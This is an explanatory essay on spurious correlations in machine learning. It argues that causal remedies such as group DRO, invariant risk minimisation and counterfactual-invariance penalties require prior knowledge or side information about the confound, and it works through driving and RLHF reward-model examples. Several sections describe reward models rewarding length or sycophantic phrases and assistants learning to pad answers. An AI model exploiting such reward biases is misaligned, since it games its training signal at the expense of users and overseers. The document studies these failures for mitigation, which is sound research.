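# Why causal remedies presuppose that the spurious variables are already known

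## Spurious variables and what it means to know them in advance

A machine learning model learns from examples how to turn an input into an output. In most datasets, several properties of the input would each be enough to predict the output, and the model may rely on one its designers did not intend. It then scores well on the usual tests but fails when circumstances change. Researchers have proposed remedies that draw on the study of cause and effect. Most require some knowledge of the unwanted property before training ends, though how much varies considerably.

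*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a neural network that learns to drive by predicting, from each camera image in a set of recordings, what a human driver did. One version of the network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the version without the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the version that uses the full images has learnt to brake when the light is on. That rule works very well in the recordings, but when the network controls the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light comes on. The car is only an illustration, but the paper also reports the effect in video games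 and simulated control tasks.

### The terms, from the one example

A *spurious variable*, or *confound*, is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but that the designers do not want the model to use. Here the label is whether the driver brakes, the spurious variable is the brake light, and the *intended feature* is what happens on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

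Many authors call the spurious variable a "confounder", but in the study of causation that word means a common cause of two variables. In the driving example, as described in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the common cause is the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and also switches on the light. The same passage, however, calls the light a confounding variable. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends keeping "confounder" for the common cause. This is sound advice because a common cause can be entirely hidden from the model, whereas a spurious variable must leave some mark on the input for the model to use it.

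Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, and the light follows the pedal with a delay of one picture. A minute of recording then holds 600 pictures, 30 of them with the brake on. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong for the first picture of the braking, when the light is still off, and for the first picture afterwards, when it is still on. It is right for the other 598 pictures, or 99.7% of the time.

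A *group label* records each picture's class (braking or not) and the value of the confound (light on or off), which makes four groups. The light rule is right on every picture in the two large groups and wrong on every picture in the two tiny ones, one of which is the onset of braking, the moment that matters to the pedestrian. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is therefore zero.

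An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and observes what changes. For example, someone could switch the light on by hand, leave the road as it is, and see that this doesn't affect whether the driver brakes. In the notation of causal inference, p(brake | light on) is the share of braking among pictures where the light happened to be on, and p(brake | do(light on)) is the share after someone has forced it on. The "do" means that the light no longer depends on whatever normally switches it. With the numbers above, the observed share is 29 out of 30, or 97%, but under the intervention it falls to the driver's ordinary rate of braking, 30 out of 600, or 5%. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model must learn the right causal structure to predict the effects of such interventions correctly.

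An *environment* is a marked part of the data in which the link between confound and label may differ from that in other parts. Recordings from a second make of car, whose light comes on only under hard braking, would form an environment if each recording were marked with the car it came from. Hospitals are the common example in medicine. An *invariance constraint* is a training requirement that the features a model uses have the same relation to the label in every environment. It would penalize using the light if the light's relation to the label differed between the two makes of car.

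### Why held-out data do not expose the error

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average error on the training data. Engineers check the result by measuring the error on examples held back from training. If they pick those examples at random from the same recordings, the light follows the pedal there too, and the light rule scores 99.7% again.

Choosing between models by held-out accuracy can even select the one that performs worse in use. De Haan and colleagues reprint a comparison by Wang and others, who trained two networks to drive in Grand Theft Auto V and gave one of them the car's past positions as an additional input. That network predicted the held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and colliding 6.5 times against 3.4.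 The collision counts vary widely, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse, since past positions also carry useful information.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a cleaner example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position, and no test on pictures generated the same way can distinguish these rules. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains more generally that when many models do equally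 well on held-out data, a training procedure that responds only to held-out performance returns an arbitrary one of them.

The problem persists in larger networks. Driving systems now commonly receive "ego status", the car's own speed and similar readings, which is closely related to the brake light. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to designs that give the planner direct access to these readings, so that it can bypass the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can reach competitive scores from ego status and navigation signals with no camera input at all. The standard driving metrics do not show the difference between models that rely on these inputs and models that use the scene.

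Data from elsewhere can show that a model has learnt the wrong rule. A test set with randomised sizes would show at once that the pixel-counting rule fails, but whoever builds that test set must already suspect size. Sometimes the failure comes to light by luck. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learnt to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan. Nobody had suspected the token beforehand. Such a failure shows that something is wrong, but people still have to find the variable responsible.

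### How much the designers may know

"Knowing the confound in advance" can mean several different things, and the remedies differ mainly in which of them they need.

| What the designers have before training ends | In the driving example |
|---|---|
| The confound's name | They know that the light predicts braking, and can mask it, label it or switch it |
| A candidate list | They have a set of separate variables that includes the light, without knowing which one is at fault |
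| Marked environments | They have recordings from cars whose lights behave differently, each marked with its car; nobody need have thought of the light |
| An assumed trace | They assume that confounds behave recognisably, for instance that models learn them sooner than the intended feature |
| None of these | They have one fleet of identical cars and no suspicion |

Designers have the widest choice of methods when they know the spurious attribute in advance. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) divides the field by whether the spurious attributes are known beforehand. Where they are known, it lists methods that optimise performance on the worst group, methods that impose statistical independence from the attribute, and methods that add training examples in which only the attribute changes. Group labels require this knowledge, because nobody can sort pictures by the state of the light without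 having thought of the light. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by defining groups by class and spurious attribute.

Knowing the name of a spurious variable helps less than it may seem, for two reasons. First, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that the need for group labels hinders many methods in practice, since annotating by hand is often infeasible. Second, naming one spurious variable does not identify the others. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), the images contained two confounds, style and colour, and the experimenters treated only style as known. The results suggest that methods using group labels reduce reliance on the known shortcut but not necessarily on the other.

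A list of candidate variables does not identify which ones are spurious. If each of *n* variables may or may not be a true cause of the driver's action, there are 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten variables give 1,024. De Haan and colleagues search through such possibilities by intervention. However, the list must consist of separate variables, and a camera image does not provide them, because no single pixel represents the light or the pedestrian.

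With marked environments, designers don't have to think of the light in advance, but their data must include at least one environment where it behaves differently, and must keep the marks that tell the environments apart. If every car in the fleet has the same wiring, marking the data by car doesn't help with this confound.

An assumed trace requires even less prior knowledge. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* finds two such assumptions behind many detection methods: that shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features, and that some examples lack the shortcut. Delzer and Bender describe Just Train Twice, a method that uses both. It trains a first model, treats that model's mistakes as a stand-in for the small groups, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. On the driving data, the mistakes would include the first picture of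 each braking, as intended. They might also include a picture of a pedestrian half hidden by fog, which is difficult for reasons unrelated to the light.

The assumptions can also be false. The survey notes that models sometimes pick up a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the real thing, and if the light and pedal always occurred together, every example would contain the shortcut. Some knowledge of the confound also tends to be needed later. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) observes that several methods that infer the groups during training still need true group labels on the validation data to choose between versions of the model, which means someone has identified the confound by then.

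Where none of these holds, the confound is *unanticipated*, meaning the designers did not name it, list it or deliberately vary it. They may have overlooked it, as happened with the metal token. It may also be something they could not have put into words, such as the high-frequency image patterns mentioned by Geirhos and colleagues, which networks can use but which are almost invisible to the human eye.

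### Finding a variable and judging it unwanted

Researchers in this area often conflate the question of which variables a model uses with the question of which of those variables are unwanted. An experimenter can test whether a model uses lighting, for example, by changing the light in a picture and watching the model's output. But no experiment on the model can show whether its use of lighting is unwanted, because that depends on what the designers intend.

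Definitions in the field blur the two. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a correlated feature spurious once the classifier picks it up, and *Spawrious* (2023) does much the same. Both add the term "harmful" for cases where the feature alone is enough to trigger the prediction, as when a classifier labels bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* starts from the task instead. It takes a set of relevant features as given and calls any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set spurious. Its running example is a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds and may rely on the background. If the designers care about the bird's own characteristics, the background is spurious. If they wanted to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance spurious, even though the images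 and labels could be the same.

Machine learning researchers seldom use "spurious" in its statistical sense of non-causal, which would require no appeal to intentions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 (4%). The others objected to a correlation because it failed to generalise (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did harm (28%) or was one a human would not use (18%), and some papers gave more than one reason.

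This is partly loose usage, but the statistical definition would misclassify some cases. The brightness of the night does not cause the tides, but both depend on the phase of the moon, and Bell and Wang note that a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well. A designer who only wants a forecast has no reason to object. In their content moderation example, a designer does have reason to object. Minority groups are so often the target of abuse that mentions of them correlate with toxic language. This correlation is real and stable, but a filter that relies on it will penalise innocent mentions. A method that looks for correlations that vary between environments would miss this one, since it need not vary.

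Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reaches a similar conclusion for language data, where nearly every individual input feature correlates with the label. Correlation therefore cannot identify the dangerous features, and people have to apply knowledge of the domain, though not always in advance. A designer who never thought of the brake light would recognise the mistake once shown that the network was using it. Recognising a spurious variable is much easier than foreseeing it, so methods that search a trained model are useful as long as people can understand what those methods find.

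### The claim in its strict and its weaker form

In its strict form, the claim that causal remedies presuppose knowledge of the confound means that, for every such remedy, someone must be able to describe, label or set the confounding variable before training ends. A single remedy that works from a list of candidate variables or from marked environments would refute this. The search by de Haan and colleagues is an obvious case to check, because nobody tells the learner which variable is the confound.

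The weaker form of the claim is that every remedy needs some *side information*, meaning anything beyond the inputs and labels that helps distinguish intended features from spurious ones. Examples are the time of a recording, the car it came from, or a list of suspected spurious features. To refute this claim, someone would have to recover the intended feature from inputs and labels alone.

An assumed trace, such as "models learn confounds first", is hard to classify. It names no variable and adds no data, but it comes from outside the inputs and labels, and a method that depends on it works only where it is true. If such assumptions count as side information, the weaker claim becomes very hard to refute, but also rather uninformative. It would then be more useful to know how often the assumption holds for confounds that nobody foresaw.

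## What interventions, group labels and invariance constraints must be told

A causal remedy usually comes down to a formula that training must minimise, containing a variable whose value a person has to supply. Finding that variable is the quickest way to see what information the remedy requires. For interventions and group labels, it is the confound itself. Invariance constraints require something weaker, so the strict claim that the spurious variables must already be known is false for them.

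### A reward model that favours long answers

Developers often train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, and train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1 and gives even odds when the scores are equal.

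If longer answers tend to win the comparisons, the reward model can learn to reward length, and the assistant then learns to pad its answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that an earlier investigation, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), found that length often outweighed everything else in such models. They add that more data of the same kind won't help, because the new comparisons have the same bias.

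To compare the remedies, suppose two pools of raters each compare 500 pairs of answers. The longer answer wins 450 times in the first pool and 400 times in the second, or 850 times out of 1,000. Because raters are inconsistent, a reward model that judged only content would agree with them 75% of the time in each pool, regardless of the answers' lengths. If a model could learn only one rule, ordinary training would favor picking the longer answer, which agrees with the raters 85% of the time. A real network would mix the two rules, but training would still push it toward length.

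### Setting length to another value

The most literal remedy is to change the length of an answer and require that the score stay put. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this for any model f:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here X(z) is the input as it would have been if the variable Z had taken the value z, with all else unchanged. For the reward model, X is a prompt with its answer, and Z is the answer's length. Defining X(z) requires prior knowledge because we must choose Z first.

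Even with Z chosen, it may be impossible to produce the rewritten answers. Wang and colleagues note that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into the response that would have existed at length 50. Cutting half the words usually cuts some of the content too.

Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a consequence of the definition that developers can check on ordinary data, provided the data include a measurement of Z or of a stand-in for it. If a model ignores Z, its outputs should be statistically independent of Z, either overall or among examples with the same label. Wang and colleagues build this into reward modelling by sorting answers into bins by length and adding a penalty:

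preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′), summed over pairs of bins

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and with larger values of λ the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. But nobody can sort the answers into length bins without knowing the length of every answer.

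The developers also need to judge how Z came to be correlated with the label. Veitch and colleagues show that if the text causes the label, and a common cause links Z to the label, an invariant model's outputs are independent of Z overall. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review, the outputs are independent of Z among examples with the same label. The two conditions generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one can leave the model dependent on Z or discard useful information.

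Experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of penalty can matter. One planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the preferred answer 80% of the time and in the rejected answer otherwise. After ordinary training, for 93% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The overall penalty reduced this to 63%, and a version applied separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 20%. On film reviews that mentioned comedy, however, the separate version cut accuracy from 76% to 56%, while the overall version raised it to 89%. To try both and keep the better one, a developer needs a test that already targets the named confound.

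Even the right penalty enforces a condition that is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Veitch and colleagues note that a model can satisfy it and still depend on Z, for instance if some values of Z never occur in training. This is a practical worry when Z is length, because an assistant trained to maximize reward may write answers longer than any the raters saw.

A causal remedy can work without data on the common cause if the spurious variable itself is measured. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model in which an unobserved variable, user engagement, drives both the quality of an answer and its length. Ordinary regression gives length a positive weight. The remedy uses each answer's recorded length to remove from quality and preference whatever length predicts, then relates what remains, and the weight on length falls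 to about zero. Checks on later reward models also depend on knowing which variable to measure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports scores that barely vary with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across bins), and its checks cover length and sycophancy, both of which were already known confounds.

### Sorting comparisons by which answer is longer

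Group labels avoid the need to rewrite anything. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train on triplets (x, y, g) of input, label and group, and replace the average loss with the loss of the worst group. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of E_g[ℓ(θ; (x, y))]

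Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one example, and E_g is the average over group g. Sagawa and colleagues build the groups from "prior knowledge of spurious correlations", so the confound must be known before the groups can be defined. Once trained, the model makes predictions without group labels.

In the invented data, the longer answer won in one group of 850 comparisons and lost in another of 150. The length rule is therefore right on all of the first group and none of the second, while the content rule is right on 75% of each. Ordinary training favors the length rule because its average accuracy is higher, 85% against 75%. Group DRO uses worst-group accuracy instead, which is 0% for the length rule and 75% for the content rule, so it favors content.

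In published results, group DRO greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but only with a strong weight penalty or early stopping. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, but only with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. Without such a penalty, a big network can fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and minimising the largest group loss has little further effect. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task was hair colour and the confound was gender, group DRO without extra regularisation scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Stopping training early raised this to 88.3%.

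Developers can't make up for not knowing the spurious variables by labelling every variable they can think of. Ten yes-or-no confounds and two classes make 2,048 groups, more than there are comparisons in the example, so most groups would be empty or nearly empty.

### Comparing raters in different pools

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from data in marked environments. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation Φ, meaning a set of features computed from the input, on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

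minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being optimal for Φ in every environment e

R_e is the average loss in environment e. Solving this exactly is hard, so they propose a practical version with the classifier fixed at the number 1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖gradient of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1‖² ]

The gradient measures whether rescaling the output would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the classifier is not optimal there, and the penalty grows.

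Treating the two pools of raters as environments gives a counterexample to the strict claim. The longer answer wins 90% of the time in the first pool and 80% in the second, so the best prediction from length alone differs between them, and no single classifier based on length is optimal in both. The content rule is right 75% of the time in each. The constraint therefore excludes length and keeps content, even though the method was given only e, which records the pool each comparison came from, and no information identifying length as a variable.

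The main experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues has almost the same structure. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that the digit predicted the label 75% of the time, while colour predicted it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary training and 66.9% with IRM, against 73.0% for a model given only grey images. Nothing in the training data marked colour as spurious, but the experimenters knew it was and deliberately varied its link to the label. The result therefore can't show how often an unanticipated confound happens to vary between environments that people mark for other reasons.

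Splitting the comparisons at random would give IRM no differences to use, because both halves would follow the same distribution. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can create differences, but it may also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that IRM is meant to find. Shuffling together data from several sources, which is common practice, erases the information about which source each example came from.

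The guarantees are also narrow. The proof by Arjovsky and colleagues covers only linear models and requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows, although two were enough for the coloured digits. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) cites a careful comparison on image tasks in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ordinary training. So although IRM can in principle work without anyone naming the confound, it is not yet a dependable remedy.

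### A habit that nobody has noticed

Now suppose that the developers have dealt with length, but some answers also state each claim first and qualify it afterwards, a stylistic habit that nobody has noticed. The answer with this habit wins 80% of comparisons, regardless of the answers' lengths or the pool.

| Rule | All comparisons | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | First pool | Second pool |
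|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 85% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Judge the content | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Pick the answer with the habit | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Group DRO with groups based on length now selects the habit over the content, because the habit's worst-group accuracy is 80% and the content's is 75%. Groups based on the habit would expose the problem, since the habit rule is wrong on all 200 comparisons in which the answer with the habit lost, but nobody knows to form those groups. Requiring counterfactual invariance to length doesn't exclude the habit rule either. Doubling an answer's length while keeping claims ahead of qualifications doesn't change which answer the rule picks, so the rule satisfies the requirement perfectly.

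IRM also keeps the habit, because 80% in both pools looks like a stable relation. If the habit had won 80% of the time in one pool and 60% in the other, IRM could have rejected it without anyone identifying it.

Preference data may lack the variation between environments that IRM needs to detect a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two students reason that when people produce the labels, and the labelling process is much the same everywhere, the relation between input and label is often stable across environments. The students take this as good news for ordinary training, but it is a problem for a reward model, because IRM treats a taste that raters share in every pool as invariant. If the longer answer had won 85% of the time in both pools, IRM would have kept length as a feature, even if the developers knew it was spurious.

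Eisenstein describes data augmentation, causal penalties and worst-group training as partial causal models of a task, which protect against *known* shifts in the data. Some methods try to infer group labels from an ordinary model's behaviour when none are given, but Creager and colleagues show that the ideal split of the data requires access to the spurious feature or a model that already isolates it.

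### Why randomisation does not remove the need

Medicine seems to have solved this problem long ago with randomised trials, which don't require anyone to list the confounders. A coin toss decides which patients get the drug. The toss doesn't depend on age, diet or genes that nobody has discovered, so these are the same on average in both groups, and the difference in recovery estimates the drug's effect. Chance can still unbalance a single trial, but the usual statistical margins allow for that. This raises the question of whether the same method could work for answers.

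A randomized trial works because random assignment balances the groups of patients, and because the experimenters have specified the treatment and can hand it out. Suppose the pill contains an unlisted stimulant as well as the drug. Even a perfect trial would show only that the pill works, not which ingredient is responsible. An answer to a prompt similarly combines facts, length, tone and habits, so assigning answers to raters at random shows how raters respond to the whole answer. To credit the facts rather than the habit, someone has to vary one without the other.

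In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) frame reward modeling as a causal problem, with the prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. The standard assumption of no hidden confounders then concerns who scores the texts, not what they contain. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and happen to like jargon. If raters write their own prompts, the appeal of jargon cannot be separated from the expertise of the people asking. Assigning prompts at random removes this confounding, even if nobody suspected that expertise mattered.

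A second condition, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call latent positivity, is that every combination of the underlying features must occur in the data. Complete answers are seldom short, for example, and shuffling the raters doesn't produce more short, complete ones. To test what happens as this condition weakens, they took answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained reward models on data in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on data in which the correlation was negative. Accuracy on this test was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated ratings and 57.8% after training at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, it was 59.7%, compared with 67.8% on new examples that resembled the training data.

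A formula produced the labels in this experiment, so differences between raters can't explain the drop. The combinations were rare but not absent, so unlimited data would in principle have separated the two features. The paper calls random allocation the gold standard for collecting preferences, but it recommends targeted intervention on particular features, which someone has to choose.

Random collection breaks correlations that the collection procedure created, even if nobody has named them. Suppose an interface always shows the newer assistant's answer on the left, and raters lean towards whichever answer is on the left. They will then favour the newer assistant's habits because of where its answers appear. Randomizing the sides removes this advantage and any others that came with the position, including those nobody had thought of.

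Randomization also works when experimenters can separate the intended feature from everything else. Had Sagawa and colleagues paired birds with backgrounds at random, the type of bird would have been unrelated to every property of the background, including ones nobody would list, such as the height of the horizon. They could have done this because a bird can be cut out of a photograph, but nobody can separate the facts in an answer from the rest of its wording in the same way.

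Neither kind of randomisation helps if raters like the habit itself. The habit then causes their choices, and a flawless experiment would confirm this, but the designers still don't want the model to use it. Wang and colleagues allow for this case by drawing an arrow from the spurious factor directly to the human label. The simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* excludes this case because its preferences depend only on content.

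### Naming the intended feature instead

If the confounds are too many to list, designers can try listing the qualities they want instead. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method, Crome, which names no spurious variables. A large language model first lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers so that one attribute improves or worsens while the rest of the answer changes as little as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

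A second set of examples teaches the reward model what to ignore. The method pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Since neither answer addresses the question, no difference between them should affect the reward. If one answer is longer or has the unnoticed habit, the model learns not to reward it for that in this setting.

Srivastava and colleagues support the approach with a theorem. In an idealised model, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so there can be many of them and nobody has to know which they are. But the theorem assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a good attribute never changes a spurious one. Srivastava and colleagues themselves say that length changes with clarity, so the second assumption fails for the standard example of a spurious attribute.

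Crome still did well in experiments. With one base model, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%, against 82.5% for a rival method that also uses augmented data. A second test alters answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code, and Crome came out ahead on 21 of 23 alterations. Because Crome had not trained on these alterations, the result is evidence that it can resist confounds its training did not specify. But other researchers had listed all 23 to build the test, so it can't cover a habit that nobody has listed.

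The method requires a different kind of knowledge. The list of good attributes has to be nearly complete, because training doesn't protect a quality missing from the list, and the tie labels may even train the reward model to ignore it. The language model that rewrites the answers also has to avoid adding stylistic habits of its own. If it puts the claim first whenever it improves an answer, that habit will appear in every improved answer. The ties discourage the reward model from rewarding the habit, but only where the answer is irrelevant to the question. A reward model could therefore fit all the training examples by rewarding the habit in relevant answers and ignoring it elsewhere. People also can't write the list if they can't say what makes an answer good.

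### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What someone must supply | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | A variable Z, and a way to set it while leaving the rest alone | The pairs vary something else, and the score can still depend on the confound |
| Counterfactual-invariance penalty | A measurement of Z or a stand-in for every example, and a view of how Z came to correlate with the label | The penalty misses an unmeasured confound; the wrong version can discard useful information |
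| Group DRO | The confound's value for every training example | The confound can do equally well in every group and survive |
| IRM | Marked environments in which the confound's link to the label differs | The confound looks stable, and training keeps it |
| Random assignment | Control over the procedure that created the correlation, or a way to detach the intended feature | Properties that come in one text stay together |
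| Specifying the intended feature | A nearly complete list of good attributes, and a way to change them one at a time | Omitted qualities lose weight, and the rewriter's habits accompany the improvements |

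## Proofs that unlabelled data cannot say which feature is spurious

IRM can discard a confound that nobody has named, but only if someone has marked which environment each example came from. Pooled data without these marks still contain the differences between their sources, so several research groups have tried to recover the environments by algorithm. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this is impossible in general. "Unlabelled" here means only that the data lack environment marks, since each example still has its class label.

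### Two processes that produce the same data

The proof starts from an example with a binary label and two binary features. Lin and colleagues interpret the features as the shape of a handwritten digit (0 or 1) and its colour (red or green). In the pooled data, the probability that both features agree with the label is 0.6375, that only the shape agrees is 0.1125, that only the colour agrees is 0.2125, and that neither agrees is 0.0375.

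Suppose shape is the intended feature. A coin toss picks the shape, and the label copies the shape 75% of the time. The colour then copies the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. The probability that both features agree with the label is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 in environment 1 and 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 in environment 2. With equal numbers of examples from each environment, the average probability is 0.6375.

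Now suppose that colour is the intended feature. A coin toss picks the colour, the label copies the colour 85% of the time, and the shape copies the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. Both features now agree with the label with probability 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, and the average is again 0.6375. The other three probabilities match as well:

| Agrees with the label | Shape intended: env. 1 | env. 2 | pooled | Colour intended: env. 1 | env. 2 | pooled |
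|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

Anyone who has the marks can tell the two cases apart by adding the top two rows. If shape is intended, it agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments. If colour is intended, shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Without the marks, only the pooled columns remain, and they are identical. More examples don't help, because they only improve the estimates of four probabilities that are the same in either case.

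An algorithm given only the pooled data has to behave the same way whether shape or colour is the intended feature. Suppose that after training, the confound agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A model that uses shape then scores 75% if shape was intended and 10% if colour was. A model that uses colour scores 10% if shape was intended and 85% if colour was. Tossing a coin whenever the features disagree gives 42.5% and 47.5% respectively, both worse than guessing.

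The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Theorem 1 in the paper states that for any pooled distribution of this kind, another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features (direct causes of the label), at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

The proof relies on the fact that one can build up a joint distribution in any order. The original process draws the intended feature, then the label, then the spurious feature. The replacement starts from the spurious feature:

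P(spurious) × P(label | spurious) × P(intended | label, spurious)

By the rules of probability, this product equals the original distribution. The middle factor becomes a mechanism if the label depends on the spurious feature and a random number between 0 and 1. With the numbers above, the label is set to match the colour if the random number is below 0.85 and takes the other value otherwise. In this model, colour is a direct cause of the label, and nothing in the pooled data contradicts this. When there are several intended features, the proof swaps the roles of one of them and the spurious features.

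### What existing methods assume without saying so

Lin and colleagues then built both versions of the example to test existing methods. The label follows shape in CMNIST, the coloured digits that Arjovsky's group introduced, and colour in a new dataset, MCOLOR, where shape is the confound. The table gives accuracy on test sets in which the confound agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment marks given? | CMNIST (shape intended) | MCOLOR (colour intended) |
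|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the intended feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM, which was given the marks, did well on both. EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, matched IRM on CMNIST without any marks. It first trains an ordinary reference model, then sorts the training examples into two environments, choosing the split that makes the reference model's features as unstable as possible. Finally, it applies IRM or a similar method to these environments.

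In both datasets colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, so the reference model relies on colour. The ideal split then puts the examples whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour's relation to the label reverses between the two environments, so IRM drops colour and keeps shape. This is correct on CMNIST, but on MCOLOR colour is the intended feature. EIIL's training accuracy was similar on both datasets, at 72.5% on CMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR, so it is of almost no use for detecting the failure.

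EIIL therefore assumes that whatever ordinary training picks up is spurious. Learning from failure gives more weight to examples that a shallow network gets wrong. It rests on a similar assumption, but here it evidently relied mostly on colour in both datasets. These assumptions are not unreasonable, but they don't come from the data.

Creager and colleagues had found this dependence themselves by varying how often the labels in CMNIST were randomly flipped, which determines how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour did, the reference model learnt to use shape, and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when they gave it a reference model hand-coded to use colour, the confound.

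### Using a recorded time or place

A variable recorded along with each example, such as its time or place, can settle the question without anyone naming the confound. Lin and colleagues propose a method, also called ZIN, that learns a function ρ for assigning examples to environments. The function sees only the auxiliary variable, Z. Training chooses ρ to make a penalty for unstable features as large as possible, while it chooses the model to make the total as small as possible:

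minimise over the model, maximise over ρ: average loss + λ · Σ_k [loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of the best classifier for environment k]

If the model uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every inferred environment, the shared classifier is the best one for each environment and the penalty is zero.

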